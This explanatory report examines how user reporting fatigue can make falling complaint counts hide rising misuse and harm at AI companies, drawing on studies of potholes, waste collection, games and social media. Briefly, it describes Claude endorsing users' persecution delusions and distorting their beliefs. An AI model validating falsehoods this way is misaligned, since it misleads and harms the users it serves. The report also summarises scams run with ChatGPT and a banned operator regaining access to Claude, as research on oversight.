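# How User Reporting Fatigue Distorts the Misuse and Harm Signals AI Labs Monitor

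## What AI companies learn from users, and what a report count measures

User reporting fatigue occurs when people become less willing to report harm because their earlier reports took effort and brought no visible result. Most of what researchers know about it comes from social media, online games and city complaint services. It matters to companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, because they learn about some harm only when someone reports it. If people stop reporting, the number of reports can fall while the harm stays level or grows.

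"Harm" covers two situations, and a low number of reports means something different in each. An assistant may hurt the person using it, such as by confirming a delusion, or a person may use the assistant to hurt somebody else, which the companies call misuse.

### The channels that depend on a volunteer

Users and outsiders can send a company an abuse or harm report, which is a complaint about particular content or conduct. OpenAI's description of its 2024 practice listed reporting options inside ChatGPT and the GPT Store (its catalogue of customised chatbots), and a general web form. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, adds that the company will tell people whether their report led to enforcement, "as appropriate".

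Rating an answer takes less effort than reporting it, because the user only clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The rating is explicit feedback on the answer, and a thumbs-down may mean only that the user found it dull. But Anthropic's usage policy, in the copy archived as ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), invites people to report harmful outputs by email or with the thumbs-down button, so the same click can express mild annoyance or a serious warning.

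Flaw reports come from red-teamers (people who test a system by trying to make it fail) and outside researchers. Anthropic has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and uses the company HackerOne to run private bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they find. These reporters search for flaws deliberately, so the number they find depends partly on how many of them are searching.

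Companies also receive signals that don't depend on user complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several classifiers (here, AI models that look for particular rule violations) during conversations, and comparing uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. Staff can also investigate accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and investigations. Researchers can also analyse conversations in bulk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe forms, appeared in fewer than one conversation in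 a thousand. That estimate didn't require users to notice a problem, but the study's trend over time relies on conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Distortion potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers warn that a change in who sends feedback could explain part of the rise.

Ban totals are an imperfect measure of misuse because they also grow when detection improves, rules tighten or more people sign up. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second, but misuse did not necessarily double. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays the second figure from the company's own page.

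### From harm to count

A simple chain connects the harm that happens with the number of reports a company receives:

reports = harms × share noticed × reporting rate × share recorded

*Harms* is the number of harmful events in a period. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Each such conversation that leaves a user believing a falsehood would count as one harm. (Their headline rates measure the potential for this, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe.)

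*Share noticed* is the fraction of those events that someone recognises as harmful. A person who follows wrong medical advice and never checks it doesn't know there is anything to report. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security vendor's survey of 1,500 users in the United States and Britain, 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. Because the survey measured habits and not harms, it gives reason to expect a low share but can't be used to estimate it.

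*Reporting rate* is the share of noticed harms that someone reports to the company. Suppose a reader opens a stranger's shared ChatGPT conversation and finds a plan for harassing a named woman. OpenAI accepts reports about shared chats, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The reader can report the chat or close the tab, and fatigue affects that choice.

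*Share recorded* is the fraction of reports that end up in the figure people later read. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts each notice under the category the reporter chose, even when its reviewers decide that the content broke a different rule. If a user files a self-harm case under harassment, it is added to the published harassment count instead of the self-harm count. The figures cover only the European Union, so a report from Brazil does not appear in them.

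Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant harms 5,000 people in a month. If 40% of them notice, 5% of those send a report, and the company records 90% of the reports, the count is 90. The company cannot work back from 90 to 5,000 without knowing all three percentages, and a shift in any of them can hide a change in the amount of harm.

The formula also assumes that each report stands for one real harm, which is often untrue. OpenAI closes some notices without action because the content broke neither the law nor its terms. On social media, several people may flag the same post, sometimes as a favour. One man interviewed for Zhang, Montague and Jhaver's *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) said that when someone asks him to flag a post, "I might flag the post without even checking it". Some reports are attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian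 surveillance unit that used Claude to build a bot for mass-reporting on Telegram. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote about abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts. Both campaigns targeted social platforms, not AI companies, but a fuller version of the formula would still add false and duplicate reports at the end, and a count can overstate harm as well as understate it.

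### Why people stay silent

People use "fatigue" loosely for at least three things: expecting no result, finding the report too much effort, and getting used to the harm. Zhang and colleagues' interviews with 25 social media users help distinguish them.

One woman saw a post on Twitter claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying. She thought the platform should remove it, but she did not flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as mere opinion. Her expected response, meaning her belief about how likely a report is to be answered or acted on, was low. Another participant complained about the work of filing a report. She wanted a single button with an optional comment instead of a menu of categories, which several participants found did not cover everything they saw. Someone like her might report far more often if the form were shorter, even if the platform removed no more content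 than before.

The interviews offer less evidence of habituation. One participant described regularly seeing "really heinous comments", which might dull a person's reactions, but still flagged some of them and was choosy because so many flags "get ignored". That is again low expected response rather than numbness. With an AI assistant, a habituated user might be a student who has watched a chatbot invent references for a year and no longer thinks of an invented reference as something to report. Her silence starts earlier than the other kinds because she no longer recognizes the harm. The share of harms noticed falls before the reporting rate comes into play, so neither a quicker reply nor a shorter form would do much to get her reporting again.

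Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had recently flagged something, so their sample left out anyone who had stopped reporting altogether, the people whose accounts matter most for a theory of fatigue.

The hypothesis about AI companies is that weak enforcement lowers the response users expect, which lowers the reporting rate. The report count then falls, and a company that treats the count as a measure of harm concludes that there is little harm.

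Any of these steps could fail. Users react to the enforcement they can see, so a company that bans an offender without telling anyone may still discourage reporters. An automatic acknowledgement might keep users hopeful for a while even if nothing follows, although two of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had come to see such messages as empty promises. Some people report out of duty whatever they expect to happen, and more than half of the interviewees thought every user had a responsibility to flag. Most of the evidence on whether being ignored makes people report less comes from outside AI. The last step also assumes that the company relies on the report count, but one with good classifiers could still detect the harm as reports fell.

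### The missing complainant

Misuse can go unreported for reasons unrelated to fatigue. A person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud will not report it, and the victim may not know that a chatbot was involved.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam called "Date Bait". A network that very likely operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, human operators used ChatGPT to help pressure them into paying for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". Once a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him. He might well have complained to his bank or the police, but he had little reason to write to OpenAI, since he may have seen nothing that showed whose model had produced the messages.

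OpenAI therefore relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into its products. Those inputs suggested that the scammers were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures.

A second operation, "False Witness", went further by interfering with victims' complaints. The scammers posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, and used ChatGPT to produce bogus confidentiality agreements that discouraged those victims from seeking outside help. They also ran a copy of the FBI's internet crime site, whose complaint button led to a Telegram account impersonating the agency. The FBI issued a public alert about the scam, so some people outside the company knew about it.

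People probably report almost none of these crimes to the AI company, and that wouldn't change even if the company answered every report within an hour. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from a low count about how much fraud its model assists. A bystander can know whom to tell only when the harmful material still shows its origin, as a shared ChatGPT conversation does.

Users who are harmed may also have no complaint at the time. Conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but they had been silent earlier because they were content, not because they were tired of reporting.

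On older online services, more people were able to witness abuse. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed 13 people at 11 online service providers between April and June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Their services ranged from WhatsApp, with about two billion monthly users, to a link-sharing site with about 2,000. All 13 said their service used abuse reports, and nine said it used automated content scanning. Respondents ranked user reports as the most useful way to detect nine of 12 types of abuse, including harassment, hate speech and terrorism. Automated scanning ranked clearly first for child abuse imagery. Among the nine respondents whose services used scanning, user reports still ranked first for seven types.

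The survey is small, Pfefferkorn found many of the respondents through her own professional contacts, and "most useful" was left undefined. It is still helpful as history because it shows what made user reports valuable to those providers. Abuse on a messaging service usually has a recipient, who sees it and knows which service carried it. A conversation with an assistant often involves only one person, and in a case of misuse that person is the offender.

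AI companies' accounts of how they catch misuse fit this difference. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations and trained reviewers who judge them in context. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation and sometimes to the police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. It doesn't list user reports, though these may reach investigators through the enforcement team. For its services under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic does count user reporting as one of two pillars.

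A case Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how such a lead develops. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe fever and pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, and that mismatch led staff to investigate further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, partly through a service that hid the content by retaining no data. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

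## Whether expecting no answer makes people report less

If the fatigue theory is right, people who notice harm and know where to complain will report less when they expect no answer. When researchers ask people why they didn't report something, many say they expected no answer. Fewer studies have tracked what people did after a report succeeded or failed, and the best of those are about reports of potholes and rubbish.

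### What people say

Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) presents a nationally representative survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17, along with 2,000 parents. Of the children, 71% had experienced some kind of harm online, such as contact from strangers or hate speech, and 36% of those had reported it to the platform. That figure probably overstates how often children report harm, because the survey asked whether they had ever reported a type of harm. A child who saw fifty racist posts and reported one counts as having reported.

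Four in ten children agreed that platforms "don't respond to reports or take too long to respond". One 15-year-old boy, interviewed separately, didn't think reporting was "going to change anything". Yet 66% of the children who had reported something were happy with the outcome.

The two figures describe different groups. All 1,000 children answered the question about slow or absent responses, including the majority who had never reported anything, while only a few hundred could judge an outcome. Children who have never reported may be too pessimistic about reporting, and they won't find out if that keeps them from trying it. Or the children who reported may have used services that respond better. Several said that games had shown them another player's warning or the length of a ban, but they didn't know what happened on other platforms. Being happy with the outcome also didn't always mean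 being told about it, since 28% of those who reported said nobody had ever updated them. Because Internet Matters questioned each child only once, the survey can't show whether a bad outcome stopped anyone from reporting again.

Children also had other reasons not to report. About a third (35%) thought reporting took too many steps, and 31% didn't understand the categories. Some didn't know how to report, but Internet Matters doubts that this is the main obstacle, since most children did know. Among Instagram's child users, for example, 67% knew how to report and 82% knew how to block. Others worried about being found out, especially if the person they reported went to their school, and a faster reply wouldn't address that worry.

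Children may be less likely to report harms that seem minor, but that doesn't seem to explain all the differences in reporting rates. Of those whom other children had sexually abused or harassed online, 59% had reported it, compared with 18% of those who had seen dangerous stunts or unrealistic body images. But the lowest rate, 17%, was for nude or semi-nude images of another child, which few people would call minor. Embarrassment or fear of getting into trouble might explain that low rate. The survey's statements about barriers didn't mention embarrassment, so nobody can compare its effect with that of expecting no response.

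An older poll of adults found more discontent. HateAid's *Unsatisfied and helpless* summarises a 2022 survey of 10,000 people in France, Germany and Sweden, conducted while the European Union was still preparing its Digital Services Act. Of those who had reported violent content to a social media platform, 49% were unsatisfied with how the platform handled it, and 36% didn't know what had happened to their report. These people had reason to expect little from reporting again, but they may still do it.

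Interviews come closer to showing whether being ignored leads people to report less, because people can describe how it affected them. Several of the social media users who spoke to Zhang and colleagues said that ignored flags and a lack of communication made them less likely to flag in future. One had flagged an account and couldn't find out what became of it. "I have no means to actually see the status of my reporting," she said. Three others had received some message from the platform, but the posts they flagged were still up weeks later. But everyone interviewed was still flagging, including one woman who suspected that it was "merely making me feel better", and what people say they will do is a weak guide to how often they will do it.

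For some people, being ignored leads to more reports. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 adults in the United States whose intimate images someone had shared, or threatened to share, without their consent. One of them filled in Google's removal form four to six times, roughly every two or three days, because websites kept putting the photographs back. Another, who was being impersonated on Instagram, reported the account every day until it came down and asked friends to report it too. A company counting those reports would see a surge from a single unresolved case.

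Others in the same study did give up, or left details out of their reports. One participant knew how badly Facebook handled reports of phishing scams and had seen Instagram leave racist comments up, and so assumed that platforms would do little about intimate images. Discord server moderators banned a teenager after she reported an abuser, so she left details out of her later report to Reddit because she feared that Reddit would ban her too. One woman stopped using Facebook and Instagram altogether, so she no longer reports anything there.

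Shame complicates these accounts. It can keep a victim from asking friends to help with reporting, since they might see the images or judge her. It can also lead her to report to the platform, because an online form doesn't require her to tell her parents or the police. Qiwei and colleagues recruited people who had at least begun a report, so their sample, like Zhang and colleagues', leaves out those who never started one because of shame or hopelessness.

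### Why the same silence can produce opposite behaviour

A simple cost-benefit model makes sense of both the people who gave up and the people who reported every day. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (2017), write it as:

R = P × B − C

A person reports when the probability that the report has an effect, multiplied by the benefit if it does, outweighs the time and effort of reporting. People don't know the true probability, so they go by the response they expect and revise that expectation after each experience.

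Suppose, using invented numbers, that filling in a form takes a bystander 1 unit of effort and that getting a stranger's nasty post removed is worth 5 units to her. She reports as long as she thinks the chance of success is above 20%. If two ignored reports lower her estimate from 30% to 15%, she stops. For a man whose own photographs are circulating, removal might be worth 500 units. He would keep reporting at a 1% chance of success, even if the form took him four times the effort.

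On this model, fatigue should stop bystanders and people with mild complaints from reporting long before it stops those in serious trouble, which would change the mix of reports as well as their number. The model treats shame only as another cost and has no term for people who report out of duty, though Sjoberg and colleagues allow that altruism may form part of B.

### FixMyStreet and the second report

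Sjoberg and colleagues tested the model on FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards people's reports of broken streetlights, potholes and other local faults to the responsible council. Their data included 399,364 reports from 154,957 users, covering February 2007 to February 2013. The median user sent one report, while the busiest sent 2,108, all of which the charity that runs the site confirmed were genuine.

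The researchers asked whether people whose first problem got fixed were more likely to report another. In the raw data, 24.1% of them sent a second report, against 13.6% of the rest. But this comparison is flawed because reporters themselves supplied about 80% of the "fixed" labels on the site. Someone who returned to mark a pothole as fixed had already shown more interest than someone who never came back. Keen users would therefore be more likely both to have a report marked as fixed and to report again, even if the fix had no influence on them.

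To deal with this, Sjoberg and colleagues dropped everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They kept the cases in which the council or another user had marked it, and compared them with unfixed problems in councils where someone other than the reporter had marked a problem as fixed before. To make sure the fix came before the second report, they counted a fix only if someone recorded it within 35 days of the first report, and a second report only if it arrived after those 35 days and within a year.

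In this narrower sample, the model's estimated probability that a user would report again was 11.6% if their problem stayed unfixed and 18.2% if someone fixed it, which is 6.6 percentage points, or 57%, higher. The often-quoted 57% therefore comes from this sample, not from all 399,364 reports. The group with a timely fix recorded by someone else contained 3,655 users.

Several things other than the fix could explain the difference. People who write clear, useful reports may be more likely both to get action and to report again. The researchers adjusted for whether the user attached a photograph, but that is only a rough sign of how conscientious someone is. Some people may also get more fixes and report more often because they report small, common faults that councils can fix cheaply. Adding 187 detailed problem categories to the analysis hardly changed the result, which makes that explanation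 less likely. Differences between councils could also matter, but the researchers adjusted for them.

The label "fixed" is also uncertain, because nobody checked the road. Some repairs went unrecorded, and repairs recorded after day 35 counted as failures, which would tend to make the estimated difference too small. FixMyStreet also emailed users when someone else marked their problem as fixed, so a user could have responded to the repair, the email or both. People with unresolved problems received an automatic email after 28 days, so a reminder to visit the site probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

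Sjoberg and colleagues say that they can't estimate a causal effect. Even if the whole difference were causal, it wouldn't explain most of the cases in which people didn't report again, since about 82% of the people whose problem got fixed didn't report again within the year either. Many presumably had nothing else to report. Attaching a photograph to the first report predicted the total number of later reports better than having the problem fixed did, which suggests that some people are more inclined to report than others.

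### Elections as a test

Councils might respond well because their residents complain a lot, rather than residents complaining a lot because their councils respond well. To find changes in responsiveness that complaints hadn't caused, Dipoppa and Grossman (2020), in *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation*, used the timing of local elections, which varies among England's district authorities. Complaints about potholes don't change election dates, but councillors who want to keep their seats may hurry repairs as an election approaches.

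Using FixMyStreet again, they found that local governments dealt with requests faster in the months before an election. Residents also sent more reports around that time, and the increase came from districts where the government was more responsive.

The argument depends heavily on the last result. An election could raise reporting by itself, because candidates knock on doors and people talk about local problems, but that effect alone should raise reports in unresponsive districts too. The pattern fits residents who weigh their chance of getting something done. The timing makes the causal case stronger than the original FixMyStreet comparison does, but responsiveness was not randomly assigned. Responsive districts might also have livelier campaigns, which would prompt more complaints there regardless of how quickly potholes were filled.

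### The Kampala experiments

Researchers in Kampala, the capital of Uganda, assigned responsiveness at random. *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, 2019) describes two experiments they ran with the city government, the Kampala Capital City Authority. The city had hired private companies to collect waste but couldn't easily find out where they were skipping collections. It needed residents to report missed collections, but residents had little reason to believe that it would listen.

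The first experiment began in November 2015. The team chose 90 of the city's administrative zones at random and tried to recruit 12 residents in each. In some zones recruiters approached people on the street, and in others they asked residents to nominate a trustworthy neighbour. Over seven weeks the team texted participants 17 questions about waste, and they could reply for free. The analysis included 1,034 people. Nominated people sent an average of 0.52 valid reports each, compared with 0.43 for those recruited on the street, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

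For the second experiment, the team recruited another 1,905 people from 97 new zones in June 2016. It then randomly chose the zones, old and new, where people would hear back from the city. Everyone in a zone got the same treatment. Reporting ran for eight weeks, from 2 July to 29 August. Everyone received 15 questions and a weekly chance to win about $10 of phone credit. The analysis covered 2,866 people.

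At the end of each week, residents in the chosen zones received two to five extra text messages saying that their answers had gone to the city's waste management unit, which was using them to draw up action plans. In some weeks, the messages also included the number of reports that the resident and their zone had sent, and an offer to answer questions. A month in, residents received a phone call with the same information.

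The city also acted on residents' reports. Each week, it wrote a plan for each of these zones, listing the reported problems, the steps to take, who was responsible and the deadlines. The researchers saw the plans, and some residents texted to thank the city for improvements they had noticed, but nobody systematically measured whether the streets became cleaner. In the remaining zones, residents received no replies, and the city didn't get their reports until the eight weeks were over.

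| When people joined | Sent at least one valid report, without responses | Sent at least one valid report, with responses | Extra reports per person over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 17.5% | 26.7% | 0.71, a rise of 79% |
| June 2016 | 34.4% | 38.8% | No clear increase |

Across both groups, hearing back added about 0.36 valid reports per person over the eight weeks. Most of that increase came from the people who had joined earliest. In the final two weeks, when the questions asked for written descriptions and few people answered, hearing back added about 0.05 reports per person among these early recruits, from a base of 0.07.

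Buntaine and colleagues expected the effect to grow with time, because new volunteers act on their existing beliefs about the government and need several reports to learn whether those beliefs are right. The gap between zones did widen towards the end. The early recruits had already been through a seven-week round without this programme of replies and action, which makes them the closest thing in the study to tired reporters. Their lower starting rate, 17.5% against 34.4% for newcomers, is consistent with fatigue, but people also stop doing any voluntary task after eight months. The team randomly assigned responses but not when people joined, so the evidence that responses affected reporting is stronger than the evidence for why the effect was larger among early recruits.

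The extra messages might have worked as reminders, but the main results held when Buntaine and colleagues excluded every report that arrived after the weekly messages went out. To test whether the phone call explained the effect, they removed the periods following the call, and most of the effect remained. They couldn't rule out that the city had shifted effort away from the zones that got no replies, and that residents there became discouraged because their service got worse. They think worse service would more likely have led to more complaints, which would make the true effect larger than the one they measured.

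People in the zones that heard back sent the city more reports that staff had to clean up or discard, and unusable reports increased by the largest proportion. Among the newer recruits, hearing back mainly produced more low-quality reports. An abuse team that started answering people could also get more reports without a matching increase in information.

The increase in reports didn't come with more goodwill towards the city. In a survey of 1,584 participants five weeks after the reporting period, those who had heard back didn't trust the government more and were no more likely to volunteer for another reporting scheme. What they had learned seems to have applied only to that service or faded quickly. In Qiwei and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, one person's bad experience with scam reports had lowered their hopes for a different kind of complaint. Disappointment might carry over to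 other kinds of reporting more easily than encouragement does, but a survey in Kampala and one American interview are weak evidence for that.

The second experiment also tested two forms of recognition, which did less to encourage reporting than evidence that someone was using the reports. Having the local council chairperson choose the reporters made no difference. Telling reporters that the chairperson would announce their names at a community meeting also made no difference, although only 38% of the chairpersons whom the team later reached had made the announcement.

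### What happened when games began to answer

Abuse in online games is closer to what AI companies worry about, and game publishers have tried telling players what happened to their reports. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Kampala because the publishers changed several things at once and released only a few figures.

In 2017 Blizzard, which makes the team shooting game Overwatch, ran a pilot that emailed players when their reports led to action. By September more than 20,000 players had received one of these emails, according to Blizzard Watch's *Latest Overwatch Developer update addresses reporting and player toxicity* (2017). In January 2018 the game's director, Jeff Kaplan, said that player reports had risen by 20% and that abusive chat in competitive play had fallen by 17%. He credited recent changes to reporting, such as telling players when Blizzard had punished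 someone they reported, according to PC Gamer's *Overwatch dev update discusses toxicity, Mercy nerfs*.

If both figures described the same matches, the number of reports per abusive incident would have risen by about 45% (1.20 divided by 0.83). But Blizzard had also just given console players a way to report from inside the game, which Game Informer's *Blizzard Is Aggressively Pursuing Eliminating Toxicity In Overwatch* (2018) says could account for a good part of the change. Players who gained a report button would send more reports whatever they expected to happen. Kaplan also credited warnings to offenders, according to Stevivor's *Overwatch toxicity still exists but is getting better, says Blizzard*, and warnings could reduce abuse without any help from reporters. Those two percentages are therefore not enough to isolate the effect of the emails.

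Blizzard thought it was a problem that players expected no response. In the forum post *Player Behavior in Overwatch*, a Blizzard developer wrote of seeing many comments from players who believed their reports were "meaningless". The company had added thank-you messages inside the game, but a fault had stopped many players from receiving them. It would have been informative to compare how often players reported again with and without the thanks, but the post gives no figures for either group.

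Blizzard later introduced a system for players to praise one another, then announced a 40% reduction in matches containing disruptive behaviour. Rock Paper Shotgun objected that it was unclear how Blizzard had recorded the reduction, and said it might reflect fewer reports. The same reduction would appear if players had grown tired of reporting.

The team behind Call of Duty (2024), another series of shooting games, published a rarer kind of evidence, comparing reports with abuse found by other means. For the disruptive behaviour that its automated voice chat monitoring detected, "only 1 in 5 users reported the behavior". The team concluded that players often don't report, and introduced messages thanking those who do. It was still only planning to tell players when it acted on their reports.

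The one-in-five figure could mean that players reported one of every five abusive incidents, or that one in five of the people who heard the abuse reported it. Under the second reading, if ten people in a match hear the abuse and decide independently whether to report it, there is still about an 89% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company can therefore still hear about abuse in a group when fatigue stops many listeners from reporting it, but when someone alone with a chatbot doesn't report an incident, nobody else is there to do so.

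The game's later figures don't show whether thanking people helped. Call of Duty's *Combating Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2025) lists more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million enforcements since the launch of Black Ops 6. Like AI companies' ban totals, those numbers can grow for reasons unrelated to how often players report.

### Acknowledgement without action

A thank-you message costs almost nothing, so companies would benefit from knowing whether it is enough on its own to keep people reporting. The Kampala study can't show this, because residents who received messages also lived in zones where the city was acting on their reports. Buntaine and colleagues combined the two deliberately. They reasoned that people wouldn't believe a message without a visible improvement, and that people who saw an improvement without a message wouldn't know their report had caused it. That is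 plausible, but testing it would require giving some zones only the messages and others only the action. FixMyStreet has a similar limitation, since the users whose problems got fixed also received an email about it.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had come to distrust acknowledgements that led to nothing, but participants in Qiwei and colleagues' study wanted to hear from platforms even when the answer was no. One appreciated Google's emails, which confirmed each submission and listed the pages Google had not taken down, because they showed where to try again. Another said a clear refusal with an explanation would be better than waiting indefinitely.

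These preferences are compatible if people want a message to tell them something true that they can use. A victim who is told "We have decided not to remove this" can turn to another website or find a lawyer, while one who is told "We will take action" may wait a week for nothing. In that case, an automatic thank-you would help mainly by reassuring people that the form worked, and it would help less as they noticed that nothing followed. This is an inference from a few interviews, and no experiment described here has measured how long the reassurance lasts.

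### How far a pothole resembles abuse

When someone reports a pothole or flags an abusive post, a volunteer spends a few minutes on a problem, other people share the benefit, and an organisation she can't see decides what to do. This similarity is a reason to expect the direction of the Kampala result to carry over. Its size may not, because the two tasks differ in ways that would change every term in the model.

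Reporting abuse is harder on people than reporting a broken streetlight. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants received insulting private messages from an account owner after she objected to a post and flagged it. Victims of image abuse may have to look at the pictures again to report them. When this burden is the main obstacle, a better chance of success may not be enough to make people report.

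Motives for reporting also differ. Dipoppa and Grossman chose to study street faults because people report them for practical reasons, which made it easier to isolate the effect of expected benefits. If more of the people who flag abuse do so out of duty or to express disapproval, fatigue should be weaker for abuse than for potholes.

Councils and residents also usually agree about what a pothole is, but a platform can read an abuse report carefully and reject it, as Instagram did when one woman reported accounts that were using her nude photographs as a profile picture. Such a report would count towards the company's share of answered reports, but the answer taught her to expect less. Sjoberg and colleagues measured what happened after a problem got fixed, so their result can't be extended to reports that are promptly rejected.

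The largest difference may be how much the reporter can see afterwards. In Kampala, residents could check the city's messages against the rubbish on their own street. A social media user can sometimes check whether a post has gone, but may never learn whether the person who posted it was banned. The user of an AI assistant can see even less. If she reports a dangerous answer and gets a better one when she asks again a month later, the company may have changed the model because of her report, changed it for another reason, or not changed it at all, since the same model can answer the same question differently. A message from the company may be her only sign that reporting did any good, and she has little way of checking whether it is true.

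## How fewer reports can make rising harm look like progress

Enforcement affects the number of reports in two opposing ways. When a company removes abusive posts or bans the people behind them, there is less harm to report. But people who see this happen may expect more from reporting, and so report a larger share of the harm that remains. Weaker enforcement should leave more harm but lead people to report a smaller share of it. In either case, the number of reports can go up or down, depending on which change is larger.

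### When the total falls

Suppose a company records the same share of its reports every year. Then the number of reports depends on how many harms people notice (H) and on the reporting rate (r). Between one year and the next, it changes like this:

reports₂ ÷ reports₁ = (H₂ ÷ H₁) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

The total falls when the right-hand side is less than 1, which means:

r₂ ÷ r₁ < H₁ ÷ H₂

If weaker enforcement doubles the harm people notice, for instance, the total falls only if the reporting rate drops by more than half.

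Suppose a company cuts its moderation team. From one year to the next, the number of harms users notice rises from 10,000 to 15,000, while the share they report falls from 10% to 4%. Reports therefore fall by 40%, from 1,000 to 600, even though noticed harms have risen by 50%. A manager who treats reports as a measure of harm would conclude that the cuts had made the service safer.

The break-even reporting rate is 10% × 10,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 6.7%. Above that, the total rises and gives at least some warning.

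| Reporting rate in the second year | Reports | Change from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no fatigue) | 1,500 | up 50% |
| 8% | 1,200 | up 20% |
| 6.7% | 1,000 | none |
| 4% | 600 | down 40% |

If the reporting rate falls from 10% to 8%, a 50% rise in harm produces only a 20% rise in reports. Fatigue can therefore mislead a company even when reports are increasing. The percentages are also easy to misjudge, because the reporting rate only has to fall by a third to cancel out a 50% rise in harm.

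The studies of potholes and rubbish give a rough idea of whether fatigue could be this strong. On FixMyStreet, people whose first problem stayed unfixed were about 36% less likely to report again than people whose problem got fixed. A drop of that size would be just enough to hide a 50% rise in harm, but it compares solving every problem with solving none, and a company is unlikely to change that much. If a company went from acting on half of all reports to acting on a quarter, and its users reacted as FixMyStreet's did, the average chance of a second report would fall by about 11%, which would hide a rise in harm of only about 12%.

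Kampala's early recruits reacted more strongly. Those who heard nothing sent about 44% fewer reports than those who heard back, which could hide a rise in harm of up to 79%. Among newer recruits, there was no clear difference between the two groups. Neither study counted how many problems each person noticed, so neither measured the reporting rate directly. Repeated disappointments might also discourage people more than a single one does. Still, a fall in the reporting rate from 10% to 4% is larger than any effect these studies found. On this evidence, fatigue alone is more likely to hide a modest rise in harm than a large one.

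### The proactive rate

Platforms often publish a proactive rate, the share of the content they acted on that they found before any user reported it. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gives the company's first figure for hate speech, from the end of 2017, as 23.6%. Users had reported the rest of what it removed. The calculation is:

proactive rate = D ÷ (D + aR)

D is the number of items the company's detectors find first, R is the number of user reports, and a is the share of reports that lead to action. For simplicity, we assume each report concerns a different item.

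Suppose the company in the example finds 2,000 items with its detectors in both years, and half of its reports lead to action. In the first year it acts on 500 reported items, so its proactive rate is 2,000 ÷ 2,500, or 80%. In the second year it acts on 300, so the rate is 2,000 ÷ 2,300, or 87%. The rate rises by seven percentage points even though the detectors are no better. If everything the company acted on was among the harms people noticed, it acted on 25% of those harms in the first year and about 15% in the second.

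Ignoring reports raises the rate further. If the company acted on only a quarter of the 600 reports, its proactive rate would be 93%, and if it acted on none, the rate would be 100%.

D can also rise without any improvement in detection, because the rate depends on who finds an item first. Suppose a user would have reported a post on Monday and a detector would have found it on Tuesday. If the user no longer bothers to report it, the company counts the post as one it found itself.

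The size of the distortion depends on how much the company relies on users to report harm. When Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, testified to the Senate in 2023, Senator Dick Durbin contrasted Meta's published figures with what users said they experienced. One of those figures, repeated in the Senate Judiciary Committee's account of the hearing, was that Meta found nearly 66% of bullying and harassment content before users reported it. If users stopped making half of the reports that led Meta to act, that rate would rise to about 80%, while a rate of 97% would rise only to 98.5%. Fatigue would therefore distort the figures most for abuse such as bullying, where about a third of the content the company acted on came from user reports.

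### Facebook's hate speech complaints

A company can also reduce complaints by changing how it handles them. In August 2019, a Facebook employee wrote an internal note called "Cost control: a hate speech exploration", which Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed to American regulators. According to Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*, about 75% of the spending analysed in the note went on reacting to hate speech and 25% on looking for it. The employee's options for saving money included reviewing fewer user reports and ignoring complaints that seemed "benign".

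The company had a practical reason to look for savings there. Newslaundry (2021), citing the Indian Express, reports that Facebook acted on "at best 25 percent" of the content that users reported. Reviewers were therefore spending most of their time on complaints that led to no action, and users had reason to expect little from reporting again.

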